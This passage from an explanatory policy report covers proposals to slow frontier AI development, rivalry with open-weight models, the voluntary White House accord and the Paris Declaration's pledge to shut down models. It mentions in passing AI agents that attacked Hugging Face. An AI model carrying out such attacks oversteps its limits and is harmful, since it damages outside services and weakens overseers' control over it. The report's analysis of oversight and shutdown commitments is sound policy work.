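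Dario Amodei made a related case in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement, the loop that Christiano fears, "is starting to happen across the industry". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither promise requires a company to slow down alone.

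Rivals are the main reason for this caution. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, while Christiano thinks fixing security might take six to 12 months. If the leading companies alone stopped for that long, open models could catch up before the work was finished. This may overstate the danger, because developers of open models can learn from the leaders and might slow down with them. But a rival that had stolen the leaders' methods might not slow down.

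A slowdown would also reduce AI companies' growth and make patients and scientists wait longer for better tools, though the companies could keep much of their current revenue by selling existing models. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's decision shows that a company can delay one release by itself, but staying behind competitors for a year would be much harder.

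Companies could promise to slow down if their rivals did. This if-then commitment would depend on rivals' conduct instead of a model's abilities, and it would need a reliable test. Evaluators inside the companies could check whether each one had slowed down, so Amodei's first step would help with his second. But the arrangement would fail if every company waited for another to move first, or if an important developer refused to take part. Governments could compel companies to join, but President Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

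### What the two accords require

Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The company's own team and board must ensure that any problems found are fixed. The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

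Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. The French presidency published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Developers commit to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. But the declaration lacks the "if" in Karnofsky's if-then framework, because it contains no capability threshold or other stated event that would oblige a developer to shut a model down. It also has no penalty for failing to do so.

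The signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a government could make parts of the declaration enforceable by passing its own law. The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.
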